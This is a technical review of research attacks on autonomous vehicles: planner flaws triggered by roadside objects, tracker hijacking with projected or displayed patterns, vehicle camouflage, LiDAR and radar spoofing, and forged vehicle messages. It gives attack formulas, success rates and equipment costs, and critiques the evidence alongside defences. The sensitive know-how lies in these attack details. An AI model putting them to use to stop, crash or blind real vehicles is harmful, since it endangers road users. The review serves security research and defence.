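An object at the roadside can also stop a self-driving car that has detected everything correctly. *Too Afraid to Drive* looks for such cases with a tool called PlanFuzz. It starts from rules that any sensible planner should follow, such as that the car should keep going if all stationary objects are outside the lane. PlanFuzz then moved virtual objects around, while still meeting the rule's conditions, until the planner broke the rule. It gave the planner the objects' true positions and sizes, so perception errors could not have caused the failure.

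PlanFuzz found nine flaws across two versions of Apollo's planner and one version of Autoware's. Seven could make the car stop permanently, one could prevent a lane change that the car needed to reach its destination, and one could cause an emergency stop. Eight of the flaws came from settings or rules that were too cautious, and the other looked like a programming mistake.

One of the flaws in Apollo made its planner treat an empty lane as blocked because of objects just outside it. The planner kept 0.4 metres clear of any stationary object and used a car width of 2.11 metres. In a narrow urban lane of 2.7 metres, with an object just outside each edge, subtracting 0.4 metres from each side left 1.9 metres, which was less than the car's width.

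Another flaw involved four-way stops, where vehicles take turns in order of arrival. Apollo kept a list of vehicles and bicycles that had arrived first, but it included any within five metres of the centre of a lane, so bicycles parked beside the road could end up on it. The car then waited indefinitely for them to take their turn. The planner wrongly predicted that the bicycles would go, but their boxes stayed still and the software recorded no false motion.

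Autoware's safety margin was 1.2 metres, wider than Apollo's. In a simulation with cardboard boxes well outside the lane, the car stopped about 10 metres before them and was still stopped there half an hour later. The researchers then set up a similar scene in a car park, with a cardboard box and a rubbish bin beside a marked lane 3.5 metres wide. For safety, a person drove the car, a real Lincoln MKZ, and the researchers ran Autoware on the LiDAR recordings. The software detected both objects correctly and decided to stop in every frame. This test is level 3, like the cardboard test by Lou and colleagues.

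This approach suits someone who wants to block traffic better than false motion does. The objects' exact positions matter less because they don't have to cause a precise error in a neural network, and the decision to stop lasts as long as they stay there. But it works only if the victim's planner has such a rule. The tests covered open-source software from 2022 or earlier, and they don't show whether the companies that now run driverless cars use similar margins.

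The remedies are different too. A better detector would not help, because the detector made no mistake. Developers could reduce the safety margin, but they may have chosen it to prevent real collisions. *Too Afraid to Drive* suggests a margin that shrinks as the car slows down, so the car could creep past the boxes.

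## Can printed or projected patterns create false motion for cameras?

The cardboard sheets misled a detector that used only LiDAR. To create false motion for a camera, an attacker has to change how the scene looks, for example with a printed pattern, a projector or a screen. One wrong detection is rarely enough, because tracking software is designed to tolerate occasional detector errors.

### Why hiding a car for one frame does little

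A tracker typically uses two thresholds to filter out errors. It starts a new track only after the detector finds an object in H frames in a row, and it deletes a track only after R frames without a matching detection. *Fooling Detection Alone Is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2020) cites recommended values of H = 6 and R = 60 for a camera that records 30 frames per second. If a pattern hides a car for one frame, the tracker moves the car's box forward at its last known velocity and matches it with the car in the next frame.

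To remove the car from the tracker's output, the pattern would have to hide it for 60 frames in a row, or two seconds. Jia and colleagues conclude that such an attack needs a success rate above 98%, because hiding the car in only 59 of the 60 frames fails. That figure may understate the difficulty. If each frame independently had a 98.3% chance of success, the pattern would hide the car in all 60 frames only about 36% of the time.

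Jia and colleagues propose a different attack, tracker hijacking. The pattern stops the detector from drawing a box around the car and makes it draw a similar one slightly to one side, close enough for the tracker to treat it as the same car. The tracker then calculates a false velocity from the shift.

The tracker in their tests uses a Kalman filter, which combines a prediction with each new detection. In simplified form, with velocity in pixels per frame, the update is:

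predicted position = last position + velocity

new position = predicted position + g · (detected position − predicted position)

new velocity = velocity + h · (detected position − predicted position)

The numbers g and h determine how strongly the track responds to a detection. A full Kalman filter recalculates them at every frame and makes them smaller if its settings assume a noisy detector, so the attack becomes a little harder.

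Suppose a parked car's box is 100 pixels wide, g is 0.5 and h is 0.1. The tracker matches a detection to a track if their overlap (the area they share divided by the total area they cover) is at least 0.3. In each attacked frame, the false box appears 50 pixels beyond the predicted position, which gives an overlap of 0.33.

| Attacked frame | Predicted position | False detection | New position | New velocity | Next prediction | Overlap of next prediction with the real box |
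|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 50 | 25 | 5 | 30 | 0.54 |
| Second | 30 | 80 | 55 | 10 | 65 | 0.21 |

If the attack stops after one frame, the tracker matches the real box again and starts to correct the error. If it lasts two frames, the real box overlaps the track too little to match, and the track keeps sliding at 10 pixels per frame for up to two seconds, even though the detector now places the box correctly. If the box shows the back of a car 1.7 metres wide, this is a false sideways speed of about 5 metres per second. The real car gets its own track only after the detector has found it in six more frames, which takes 0.2 seconds.

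Jia and colleagues tested two versions of the attack. In a move-in attack, a parked car seems to enter the victim's path, which could cause an emergency stop. In a move-out attack, the car ahead seems to leave the lane, and the victim may drive into it. They selected ten suitable video clips for each version from a random sample of 100. The attack needed two to three frames on average and succeeded nearly every time with three. An attack that only hid the car for three frames succeeded at most 25% of the time.

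Move-in attacks, which make a parked car seem to shift towards the road, generally needed fewer frames. A parked car already appears to move away from the victim's path when seen from a passing camera. The false shift reverses this motion, so the tracker is less likely to match the car's real bounding box afterwards.

How long the false motion lasts depends on R, the number of frames a track survives without a matching detection. Jia and colleagues note that real systems usually use smaller values than the recommended ones, and they also tested R = 5. At that setting, a hijacked track survives for only a sixth of a second. But an attacker who wants to hide the car then needs to hide it for only five frames, so lowering R to limit false motion makes hiding the car easier.

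The near-perfect success rate also rests on the assumption that a pattern can produce the required box. *ControlLoc* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Jia and colleagues specified the false boxes by hand instead of obtaining them from the detector. When Ma and colleagues reproduced the method for generating patterns, it succeeded in about 21% of digital tests and in none of their physical tests. Ma and colleagues were promoting a competing method, but Jia and colleagues also describe their own evaluation as digital and leave physical patterns to future work. Jia and colleagues' result is therefore good evidence of a weakness in the tracker, but it does little to show that a printed pattern can exploit it.

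### Projecting noise onto the street

*Physical Hijacking Attacks against Object Trackers* (Muller, Man and colleagues, 2022) moved hijacking from recorded video to the physical world with an attack called AttrackZone. It targets Siamese trackers, which compare a stored image of the object with each new frame and produce a heat map of where the object probably is. Unlike the tracker above, a Siamese tracker doesn't rely on an estimate of velocity, so a brief false velocity would not move its box off the object. AttrackZone instead projects visual noise that makes the object look like background and another part of the scene look like the object.

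The attacker films the scene from roughly the victim's viewpoint and uses a 3D scan to find surfaces that can take a projection, such as walls, signs and vehicles, but not sky or glass. The attacker then computes noise patterns using an open-source Siamese tracker and discards any whose effect a Kalman filter would largely undo. If the victim's route is known, the attacker can prepare the patterns in advance and project 30 per second. Muller and colleagues managed about 2.5 per second when they computed the patterns on a laptop during the drive.

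For the road tests, the researchers used a small portable projector and drove a pickup truck or a saloon car in front of the victim vehicle. The street tests took place at night on quiet residential roads. The researchers aimed to make the vehicle ahead seem to move out of the way, and counted a trial as a success when the tracker's box no longer overlapped the object's original region. The average success rate was 89% with patterns prepared in advance and 80.8% with patterns computed during the drive.

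These averages come from few trials. Muller and colleagues report nine prepared attacks for each of the three trackers they used to design the noise, including one on a pedestrian in front of a security camera. They ran 22 attacks with patterns computed during the drive. Some of the published percentages fit seven trials better than nine. The averages pool the trials, so they don't show how success changes with speed or distance.

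In successful physical attacks, the projected noise covered about 62% of the victim camera's image on average. Attacks typically took 0.3 to 3 seconds of continuous projection. Half of the failures with prepared patterns happened because other light, such as the tail lights of the vehicle ahead, washed out the noise. The other half happened because the scene had changed since the attacker computed the patterns, for example when another car drove past. In daylight, the attack would need a much more powerful projector.

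Muller and colleagues judged success by running the trackers on the victim's video. This is an open-loop test at level 3, so the success rates measure displaced boxes, not collisions. They also tried a noise filter designed to prevent hijacking. It didn't undo the successful attacks, and in some scenes it displaced the box even when there was no attack.

It is unclear how much the result applies to driving, because Muller and colleagues tested trackers that follow one object at a time, while a self-driving car has to follow many. They say that some commercial systems extend Siamese tracking to several objects. Ma and colleagues argue that the attack can't be adapted to the usual multi-object trackers, because it depends on labelling everything in the image as either target or background, and on gradients that those trackers don't provide.

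### A screen on the back of a car

Ma and colleagues attacked the same kind of tracker that Jia and colleagues had studied. Their attack, ControlLoc, uses a monitor because a fixed print can't change from one frame to the next. The displayed image first has to create a false box in the right place, then make the boxes around the real car disappear. The attacker can hide four or five altered frames in an ordinary advertising video, so a person watching the screen is unlikely to notice them.

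ControlLoc first searches for the best place on the vehicle to put the pattern, then optimises the image. One part of the loss controls which boxes appear or disappear, and another controls the position and shape of the false box. These two goals can conflict. The false box also has to land within a narrow range, close enough to the existing track for the tracker to match it but far enough away to produce a high enough false velocity.

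The attacker must know everything about the detector and when the tracker accepts a match, but doesn't need to know the rest of the tracking software. The threat model also lets the attacker film the road in advance.

On two driving datasets, ControlLoc succeeded in an average of 98.1% of cases across combinations of four detectors and four trackers. Ma and colleagues then showed the pattern on a screen on the back of a real car and tested it outdoors with different backgrounds, lighting, angles and directions of false motion. It succeeded 79% of the time on average. A screen produces its own light, so it doesn't need darkness as a projector does, but the average doesn't show how well the attack works in any particular light or at any particular distance.

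Ma and colleagues tested the attack's effect on driving by running Baidu's Apollo software in the LGSVL simulator. The attack caused an unnecessary emergency stop in 96.3% of cases and a collision in 72.5%. This test was closed-loop but simulated, so the evidence for the physical screen (level 3) and for the complete driving response (level 2) comes from separate experiments.

*Dynamic Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Driving Systems* (Chahe, Wang and colleagues, 2024) also used changing displays. Ju and colleagues list it with AttrackZone and ControlLoc among the earlier attempts to hijack a tracker over several frames.

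### A fixed pattern that changes with the viewing angle

A screen or projector needs power and has to show the right image at the right moment. Ju and colleagues tried to produce a similar sequence of errors with a pattern that never changes. They wanted the pattern's effect to grow as the victim's viewing angle changed, whereas earlier designers of physical patterns looked for ones that had the same effect from every angle.

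The geometry of passing a car makes false motion plausible. Suppose a car 1.7 metres wide and 4.5 metres long stands 3 metres to one side of the victim's path. In the victim's camera image, the side of the car makes up about a quarter of its visible width from 20 metres behind it, and about 46% from 5 metres. A pattern on the side therefore fills more of the car's image as the victim approaches, and a designer can try to make the pattern shift the detected box further towards the road.

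After using a planner to choose the direction and step size of the drift, Ju and colleagues optimise the pattern over three consecutive frames. If dₖ is how far the box has moved in the harmful direction in frame k, and s is the desired step between frames, the search maximises

Σₖ dₖ − λ · Σₖ (dₖ₊₁ − dₖ − s)²

The first sum rewards large shifts, and the second, weighted by λ, penalises uneven ones. For example, shifts of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 metres add up to 1.2 metres, and so do shifts of 0.6, 0 and 0.6 metres. If s is 0.2 metres, the first sequence has no penalty, while the second has a penalty of 0.8 times λ. To a tracker, the first sequence looks like a car steadily changing lanes, while the second would look like detector noise. Other terms keep the box's size, heading and confidence close to normal and restrict the pattern to printable colours.

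The pattern covers the bodywork except for the windows, mirrors and tyres. It exists only in altered nuScenes images, not on a real car.

They chose 220 scenarios in which a vehicle ahead was close to the victim's future path but not in it, and the viewing angle changed enough. They tested three camera-based detectors, BEVDet, BEVDepth and FastBEV++, each with two combinations of tracker, predictor and planner. An attack counted as a success if the planner called for braking of at least 3 metres per second squared during the three frames.

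| Test | Scenarios | Average shift in the third frame | Hard braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two main categories, on scenarios not used in the design | 120 | 0.52 m | 55.3% and 62.2% on the two pipelines |
| Ten smaller categories, on the scenarios used in the design | 100 | 0.89 m | 75.6% |
| Vans ahead on the right, travelling the same way (one of the ten) | 8 | 0.93 m | 87.5% |

The first row is the fairest test. For each main category, Ju and colleagues designed a pattern on four-fifths of the scenarios and tested it on the rest, repeating this until they had tested every scenario. In 70.8% of cases, the box moved further and further from its normal position. The average shifts in successive frames were 0.12, 0.29 and 0.52 metres. If the frames were half a second apart, as nuScenes annotations are, this is a false sideways speed of about 0.4 metres per second, close to that of the hypothetical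 drifting box in the first part of this reference. The predicted paths moved by about 3 metres on average.

The paper's abstract gives a maximum success rate of 87.5% as the main result. That is seven successes in eight scenarios, and Ju and colleagues used the same eight scenarios to design the pattern. Even if they had tested it on eight new scenarios with the same result, the 95% Wilson interval would be 53% to 98%. The result shows what a pattern made for a particular situation might achieve, but it is weak evidence about other streets.

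The main results don't include a hard-braking rate for the same scenes without a pattern, but an additional test gives a rough idea of how much this omission might matter. When Ju and colleagues removed the term that rewards large shifts, the box moved only 0.12 metres in the third frame, yet the planners still braked hard in 15.8% and 23.3% of cases. With the full method and the same detector, the rates were 57.5% and 65.0%. The larger shift clearly matters, but some of the planners may have been close to braking anyway.

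A similar test supports the idea that changing viewpoints strengthen the effect. When the researchers did not select scenes for large changes in viewing angle, the third-frame shift fell from 0.68 to 0.48 metres, and hard braking fell to 35.0% and 51.7%. The pattern still retained much of its effect.

Ju and colleagues report the abandoned overtaking manoeuvre in only one case study. In that scene, the box moved 1.16 metres by the third frame, and the forecast path came within 0.05 metres of the victim's planned path. They also suggest that a parked vehicle with the pattern could make passing cars brake hard, but they grouped the test scenarios by whether the vehicle was travelling in the same or the opposite direction and didn't report results for parked vehicles separately.

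### An unknown detector

The attack depends heavily on knowing the detector. This table shows the average shift in the third frame when Ju and colleagues designed a pattern on one detector and tested it on another. A negative number means the box moved the wrong way.

| Pattern designed for | Tested on BEVDet | Tested on BEVDepth | Tested on FastBEV++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEVDet | 0.68 m | 0.01 m | 0.05 m |
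| BEVDepth | −0.09 m | 0.43 m | 0.13 m |
| FastBEV++ | 0.11 m | 0.10 m | 0.47 m |

The largest shift that transferred between detectors was 0.13 metres. The threat model allows an attacker to design the pattern on a substitute detector, but these results give little reason to expect this to work. The abstract claims robustness across perception models, which is true only if the attacker designs a new pattern for each one. Transfer between types of vehicle worked better. Patterns designed for SUVs and adapted to saloon cars, or the reverse, moved the box by about 0.35 metres.

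AttrackZone transferred much more successfully, but its three trackers were similar and used the same type of neural network. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2023) say in *F&F Attack* that attacks on the step that matches detections to tracks may have to be designed for a particular model and therefore generalise poorly. An attacker trying to mislead a commercial car would probably need its detector or a very close copy. Ju and colleagues expect end-to-end systems to be vulnerable to persistent errors too, but they tested only modular pipelines.

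### From a rendered pattern to a painted car

Printing the pattern would introduce errors that a rendered image can avoid. Restricting the pattern to printable colours helps, and the search uses expectation over transformation to allow for small changes in the vehicle's position, angle and size. But a real covering also has seams and reflections, and it may stretch over curved panels. The 3D-printed turtle described earlier shows that a pattern can still work after manufacture, but it only had to make a classifier give the wrong label, whereas this pattern has to produce three shifts of increasing size.

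In Ju and colleagues' tests on individual scenarios, the box moved further in brighter light, so dusk or heavy cloud would probably weaken the attack. Rain could cause reflections on the bodywork and leave drops on the camera lens, and dirt could cover part of the pattern. Bright light weakens a projected pattern, so the two methods suit different times of day.

The shift was also larger when the vehicle was closer, because the pattern filled more of the image. This limits how early the attack can work. A victim car travelling at 15 metres per second and braking at 3 metres per second squared needs 37.5 metres to stop. If the pattern works only within 20 metres of a parked car, the victim car will pass the parked car before stopping, and the false motion may end as soon as the pattern leaves the camera's view. Slower relative movement also made the attack stronger, although these comparisons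 come from recorded traffic in which speed, distance and angle vary together.

The test is open-loop and covers only three frames, so it doesn't show whether the braking would continue. On a road, braking would slow the change in viewing angle that the attack relies on.

Ju and colleagues suggest physical consistency checks as a defence but don't test any. The pattern keeps the box's heading nearly constant while the box moves sideways, which a parked car can't do because its wheels only roll forwards or backwards. A limit on changes in heading, like the one Lou and colleagues proposed, would miss this, but a rule against sideways sliding could catch it. The rule would be less useful for a moving vehicle. A car travelling at 10 metres per second needs to turn only about 2 degrees to drift sideways at 0.4 metres per second, and a detector could easily make a heading error of that size without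 an attack.

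## Can laser, radar or radio signals fake a road user's motion?

A pattern on a vehicle changes the camera's image, but the camera still records the light accurately. Spoofing, or sending false signals to a LiDAR or radar, makes the sensor measure the wrong distance or speed. A false radio message can even report a moving vehicle that no sensor has detected.

### How a false echo becomes false motion

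A time-of-flight LiDAR measures the time t between sending a laser pulse and receiving its reflection, and calculates the distance as

d = c · t / 2

where c is the speed of light. If the sensor accepts a false pulse that arrives 20 nanoseconds before the real reflection, it places the surface 3 metres too close. A single false distance is only an error in position, but a sequence of them can create false motion. If the sensor scans ten times a second and the false distance shrinks by 1 metre per scan, the tracker records an object approaching at 10 metres per second.

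Each false point must lie in the direction the LiDAR is measuring when the attacker adds it. To make an object seem to move sideways, the attacker must therefore add points in new directions and stop adding them in the old ones, timing both to the scan.

Car radar usually sends chirps, which are short signals whose frequency rises steadily. By the time a reflection returns, the radar is already transmitting at a higher frequency. The difference f between the two frequencies gives the distance:

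d = c · f / 2S

Here S is the rate at which the frequency rises. The radar obtains speed from the reflection's phase, its position in the wave cycle, which changes slightly between chirps if the object is moving towards or away from the sensor. If the phase changes by φ, the speed is

v = λ · φ / (4π · T)

where λ is the wavelength and T is the time between chirps. An attacker can falsify the distance by shifting the frequency of the returning signal, and the speed by shifting its phase.

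*MadRadar* (Hunt, Angell and colleagues, 2023) explains that a false object has to change position in line with its false speed for the attack to reach the tracking and prediction modules. For example, a false car that is 40 metres away and approaching at 10 metres per second should be 39.5 metres away 0.05 seconds later.

### Adding, removing and moving objects

The simplest way to add an object to LiDAR data is to record the sensor's pulses and send them back late. This can only create an object in the same direction as the attacker and further away. To place one elsewhere, the attacker has to predict when the LiDAR will fire in each direction and time the false pulses to match.

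An attacker can hide an object by replacing its real reflections with false ones. One method makes the points appear so close that the sensor discards them. Another floods the sensor with rapid pulses, which scatters the points at random distances and destroys the object's shape. The attacker doesn't need to predict the scan to use flooding.

To make a real road user appear somewhere else, the attacker has to hide the real object and add a copy in the false position.

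Most of the strongest LiDAR results concern removing an obstacle from the data, which is a different failure from faking its motion. When a pedestrian disappears from the data, the attacked car's software soon has no forecast for that pedestrian. The tracker may briefly carry the old track forward, but this creates false motion only if the pedestrian changes speed or direction while hidden. Removal can still be more dangerous than false motion.

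### What nine LiDARs revealed

Until 2023, researchers had tested these attacks almost entirely on one older sensor, the Velodyne VLP-16. *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues, 2023) studied three older and six newer LiDARs, and reported its main measurements for seven of the nine.

One attack on the VLP-16 lidar added more than 6,000 false points across an angle of over 80 degrees, enough to reproduce the shape of a whole car. Earlier attacks had added about 200 points, so they had to exploit weaknesses in the detector that made it mistake a few points for a car.

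However, the researchers could create a chosen shape on only one of the seven sensors, the VLP-16. Another older Velodyne model fires two lasers at once, so its false points came in pairs at the same distance. The newer sensors had features that made their pulses hard to predict or imitate.

Even on the VLP-16, the false shape jumped by about 35 centimetres between scans. If these errors are independent, the apparent speed of a false car meant to stand still would fluctuate by about 5 metres per second from one scan to the next. A tracker would smooth out much of this, but a slow, steady movement towards the victim would still be difficult to fake.

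### Timing randomisation

Five of the newer sensors randomly vary the time between pulses, a feature originally meant to prevent interference from other LiDARs. An attacker who can't predict the next pulse can't control the false distance. The standard deviation of the resulting error ranged from 1.5 metres in the least random of the five, enough to blur the shape of a car, to 110 metres in the most random.

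Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues then simulated the effect on object detectors by adding these errors to the points of a false car at 15 distances. The following results are for one detector design trained on five sets of data:

| Training data | False car detected, no randomisation | With the least random sensor | Average for the five sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 100% | 2% | 30% |
| Lyft | 100% | 100% | 90% |
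| nuScenes | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Waymo's public dataset | 100% | 26% | 16% |
| Baidu's Apollo | 88% | 48% | 10% |

The protection depends heavily on the detector. The versions trained on nuScenes and Lyft could recognise a car from as few as ten points, so they also accepted a fake car whose points were badly scattered. The same sensitivity helped them detect real cars that an attacker tried to hide. Adjusting a detector to resist one kind of attack may therefore make it more vulnerable to the other.

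These figures are weak evidence about false motion. Each test used a single scan, and an attack was counted as successful if a detected box overlapped the intended position at all. A false car that the detector finds in every scan, but in a different place each time, wouldn't produce the steady path an attacker wants.

Randomisation was less effective at stopping attackers from removing objects by flooding the sensor. In an outdoor test, Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues made five real cars disappear from a detector's output for more than ten seconds.

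### Pulse fingerprinting

A LiDAR with pulse fingerprinting is designed to recognise its own reflections. The sensor the researchers tested, the Hesai XT32, appears to send two pulses per measurement and vary the gap between them. It rejects returning pulses with the wrong gap, although some false pulses match by chance. The attack added or removed only about 100 points.

That was still enough to add an object in simulation. When the researchers reduced a false car to 100 random points, the average success rate fell by only 3%. Fingerprinting worked much better against attacks that remove an object, because corrupting 100 points on a real car leaves most of its points intact.

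The researchers also ran a closed-loop simulation in which Apollo drove at 40 km/h towards a stationary car. When the removal attack began 18 metres or more from the car, Apollo crashed in all ten trials with each of three LiDARs that lacked fingerprinting, including one that used timing randomisation. With the XT32's fingerprinting, Apollo never crashed.

A more complex fingerprint would be harder to match, but eye-safety rules limit the total laser power. If a sensor divides the same power among N pulses, its range falls to roughly 1/√N of the original, so using four pulses instead of one would roughly halve it. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues recommend timing randomisation instead because it doesn't reduce the range.

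They couldn't test the LiDARs that Waymo builds for its own vehicles, because Waymo doesn't sell them. They also didn't test frequency-modulated LiDARs.

### Aiming at a car travelling at 60 km/h

The attacker has to keep the laser aimed at a small sensor while the car moves. At 100 metres, an aiming error of one degree makes the laser miss by about 1.7 metres. Earlier attacks on moving vehicles had worked only at speeds of up to 5 km/h and from up to 15 metres away.

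*On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) describes a roadside system that finds a LiDAR by the infrared light it emits, tracks it and turns the attacking laser to follow it. In stationary tests, a detector using an ordinary camera failed to find the LiDAR at 10 metres, while the infrared detector found it in at least 90% of attempts at 20 metres.

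The researchers ran an open-loop test (level 3) of the system on a private road, from up to 110 metres away. A person drove the target car, which had a LiDAR on its roof, four times at each of six speeds from 10 to 60 km/h. The researchers tried to hide a pedestrian, who stood two metres to the side of the lane, from the detector.

The researchers attacked two newer LiDARs, the Livox Horizon, which uses timing randomisation, and the Hesai AT128, which uses fingerprinting. To get past the fingerprint, the attacker has to send pulses so rapidly that some match the expected gap, but this overheats the laser. The researchers avoided this by firing at the highest rate only while the LiDAR was scanning the pedestrian.

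The table shows how often the detector missed the pedestrian. The attack columns are for 60 km/h, and the others come from the runs without an attack.

| Distance to pedestrian | Horizon, attack | Horizon, no attack | AT128, attack | AT128, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 100% | 24% | 100% | 0% |
| 50–60 m | 100% | 6% | 100% | 0% |
| 40–50 m | 100% | 11% | 100% | 30% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 0% | 87% | 47% |
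| 20–30 m | 96% | 0% | 50% | 51% |
| 10–20 m | 85% | 0% | 72% | 50% |
| 0–10 m | 85% | 50% | 27% | 68% |

Against the Horizon, the attack hid the pedestrian almost continuously until the car was about 20 metres away. A car travelling at 60 km/h needs about that distance to brake to a stop, not counting reaction time. Higher speeds did not make the attack less effective.

The AT128 result is weaker than its headline figure of 100% suggests. Between 20 and 30 metres, the detector missed the pedestrian about as often without the attack as with it. The attack had a clear effect only beyond 30 metres, which would leave the car about 0.6 seconds to react before it had to start braking. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues attribute the drop at short range mainly to their receiver missing some of the LiDAR's pulses, but the effect is hard to measure because the detector performed poorly even without an attack.

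In a separate stationary test, the same method hid a real car 12 metres from an XT32, the sensor whose fingerprinting had prevented every simulated crash in the earlier study. The detector missed the car 98% of the time over 15 seconds. Fingerprinting makes an attack harder but doesn't reliably stop one.

The researchers also made a false wall appear ahead of a car travelling at 60 km/h, whose older LiDAR had a predictable scan. The wall contained about 1,000 points when the car was 20 to 30 metres from it, but only about 250 at 50 to 60 metres. To keep the wall in one place on the road, their system had to reduce the false distance as the car approached. The same control could in principle make a false object move along the road, but they tested only a stationary wall.

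### When the software was driving

Sato, Suzuki and colleagues ran the closed-loop tests on a small development vehicle controlled by Autoware. The vehicle had one older LiDAR, and its detector grouped nearby points into objects instead of using a neural network.

In the removal test, the vehicle drove at up to 5 km/h towards an inflatable model the size of an SUV. It stopped 7 metres away without the attack, but under attack it failed to detect the model and drove into it. In the other test, the vehicle drove at up to 15 km/h towards a false wall, stopped in front of it and stayed there while the attack continued.

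These level 4 tests are stronger evidence than a planned path computed from a recording, but they don't show that a vehicle controlled by software would crash at 60 km/h. The high speeds and the automated driving came from separate experiments, with different vehicles and mostly different sensors. The researchers kept the removal test slow to avoid damage, and their test road was too short for faster driving. They describe what happened in each closed-loop test but don't give a success rate.

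The set-up also favoured the attacker in some ways. The road was straight and flat, the attacker knew the height of the LiDAR, and the system could follow only one sensor at a time. According to the researchers' slides, the device cost about $2,300, plus roughly $10,000 for laboratory equipment, and took considerable engineering work. The researchers see no major technical obstacle to using it on a public road, but say robotaxi companies may have their own countermeasures. They informed five LiDAR suppliers and eight automated-driving developers before publishing.

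Flooding leaves random scatter in the data that rarely occurs otherwise, so software could look for it. The software could then detect that part of the vehicle's view was unreliable, even though it couldn't recover the missing object. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues suggest slowing down in that case, as people are advised to do when they can't see clearly.

### False distance and speed on radar

Radar attacks can fake motion more directly, because the attacker can choose the speed the sensor reports. Komissarov (2021), in *Spoofing Attacks Against Vehicular FMCW Radar*, made a radar register a car that seemed to brake suddenly or accelerate, with distances and speeds that matched each other. But the signals travelled through 15-metre cables, as *Millimeter-Wave Automotive Radar Spoofing* (2022) points out, so the test avoided the difficulty of sending them through the air.

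Many early attacks also required detailed knowledge of the victim's radar. In *Who is in Control?* (2020), for example, the attackers stand at the roadside and know the radar's type and signal pattern in advance.

*mmSpoof* (Vennam, Jain and colleagues, 2023) describes a device that receives the radar's signal, shifts its frequency slightly and sends it back. The device doesn't have to be synchronised with the radar, and if the radar pauses to check for an attacker, the false reflection pauses too. The device estimates the details it needs from the signals it receives.

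One frequency shift affects both the false distance and the false speed, but the attacker can still choose them separately. Phase repeats after every full cycle, so many different frequency shifts produce the same false speed. The attacker can make a large change to the shift to set the distance, then a tiny one to set the speed. The device also adjusts the signal's strength, because a reflection from a nearby car should be stronger than one from a distant car.

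In the main road test, the radar was on a moving car and the attacking device stood on a tripod. The researchers tried to add 30 metres to the measured distance and 2 metres per second to the measured speed. They report median "success rates" of 98.23% for distance and 97.34% for speed, but these figures measure how accurate the shifts were, not how often the attack worked. They calculate that a 1.8% distance error on a 30-metre shift is 0.54 metres.

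Another test put the radar on a small robot that drove away from the device. The attack made the device appear to come closer in one trial and stay at a constant distance in another. This is false motion in the full sense, but to create a particular path, the attacker needs to know the real distance and speed at each moment.

Vennam and colleagues recorded the radar's measurements but not a vehicle's response, so this is level 3 evidence. They used a 24 GHz radar, whereas the latest generation of car radar works at 76 to 81 GHz, according to Hunt and colleagues. The same principle applies at the higher frequencies, but the test doesn't establish how well the device would work against a newer production car's radar.

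### MadRadar's false, hidden and displaced vehicles

MadRadar generates its own signals instead of reflecting the victim radar's. It first observes six of the radar's frames, each a series of chirps, and works out their pattern so that it can match them. The attacker doesn't need to know the radar's settings beforehand.

To add a vehicle, the system imitates a reflection with the chosen distance and speed. To hide a real one, it creates interference around the vehicle's position in the data. Radar software usually accepts a reflection as an object only if it stands out from the background, so raising the background with interference can make the vehicle disappear. The system can also hide a vehicle and show a false one elsewhere at the same time. Hunt and colleagues say that nobody had demonstrated removing or displacing an object in this type of radar before.

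Reportedly, 90% of false objects were within 1.09 metres of the intended distance and 0.12 metres per second of the intended speed. The speed is accurate enough to distinguish a parked car from one moving forward at 0.5 metres per second, although the position is less precise.

Hunt and colleagues tested the attack in simulation and with a physical prototype, and report success rates above 95%. They attacked only the radar and did not consider the car's other sensors, so the results show that an attacker can change the radar's output, but not that a car with cameras and LiDAR would treat the false vehicle as real.

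mmSpoof and MadRadar change distance and radial speed, but not direction. They are suited to making a vehicle ahead seem to brake or come closer. They couldn't by themselves make a parked car seem to slide sideways into the road, the false motion that the cardboard and camouflage attacks were designed to create.

### Making radar harder to imitate

Several defences make the radar's signal less predictable. *Millimeter-Wave Automotive Radar Spoofing* describes radars that vary their chirps or hop between frequencies at random, and a method that rejects any reflection the radar can't match to a beam it sent. These defences work better against an attacker who has to generate a convincing signal than against a device that returns the radar's own signal, because the returned signal keeps much of the variation.

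The *mmSpoof* slides suggest changing the signal's parameters with every chirp. This could help because, under the distance formula, a fixed frequency shift that adds 30 metres at one rate of frequency rise adds only 15 metres when the rate doubles. A false car would therefore jump between chirps, while a real one would stay at the same distance. To prevent the jumps, the attacker would have to measure and correct for each change almost immediately.

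Slower changes to a radar's parameters may not be enough, because Hunt and colleagues report successful attacks on radars that used basic parameter randomisation. The slides also recommend using higher-resolution radar and comparing its data with other sensors.

*RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation* (2025), a survey of attacks on radio sensing, also covers reflective and absorbent objects that alter radar measurements without a transmitter. Unpredictable chirps offer little protection against such objects, because the radar receives genuine reflections of its own signal.

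### Road users that exist only in messages

Some vehicles broadcast their position, speed and heading by radio several times a second, so that others can react to them before they come into view. An attacker can send a false message without aiming at a sensor or imitating a reflection.

Suppose a transmitter in a parked car sends messages reporting a vehicle on an empty side road, 60 metres from a junction, then 58.5 metres, then 57 metres, at intervals of 0.1 seconds. A car that accepts these messages would record a vehicle approaching at 15 metres per second and predict that it will reach the junction in about four seconds. The sender can describe movement in any direction and make the reported position, speed and heading agree exactly.

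Digital signatures can prevent an outsider from posing as an approved sender or altering a message on the way. But a signature doesn't prove that the reported position is true, because an attacker who controls an approved transmitter, or the position data fed to it, could send a false report with a valid signature.

In shared perception, vehicles also exchange information about objects they have detected. An attacker could use a vehicle to report a pedestrian or another car that doesn't exist, without posing as that road user. False reports are hardest to check when they describe areas the receiving car can't see, which is also where accurate reports are most useful.

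The receiving car could compare the report with those of other vehicles that can see the same area. It could also reject reports of impossible movements, but a careful attacker would avoid these. If the car waited for a second vehicle to confirm every report, it would lose some of the early warning that shared perception is meant to provide. It could instead respond to an unconfirmed report by slowing gently, without emergency braking.

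The danger depends on how much the car relies on messages. The victim in the camera, LiDAR and radar tests described above relied on its own sensors, so a false message would have had no effect. A system that only warns a human driver is less exposed than one that adds reported vehicles directly to the planner's list of road users.

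## Does a fooled model lead to a dangerous vehicle?

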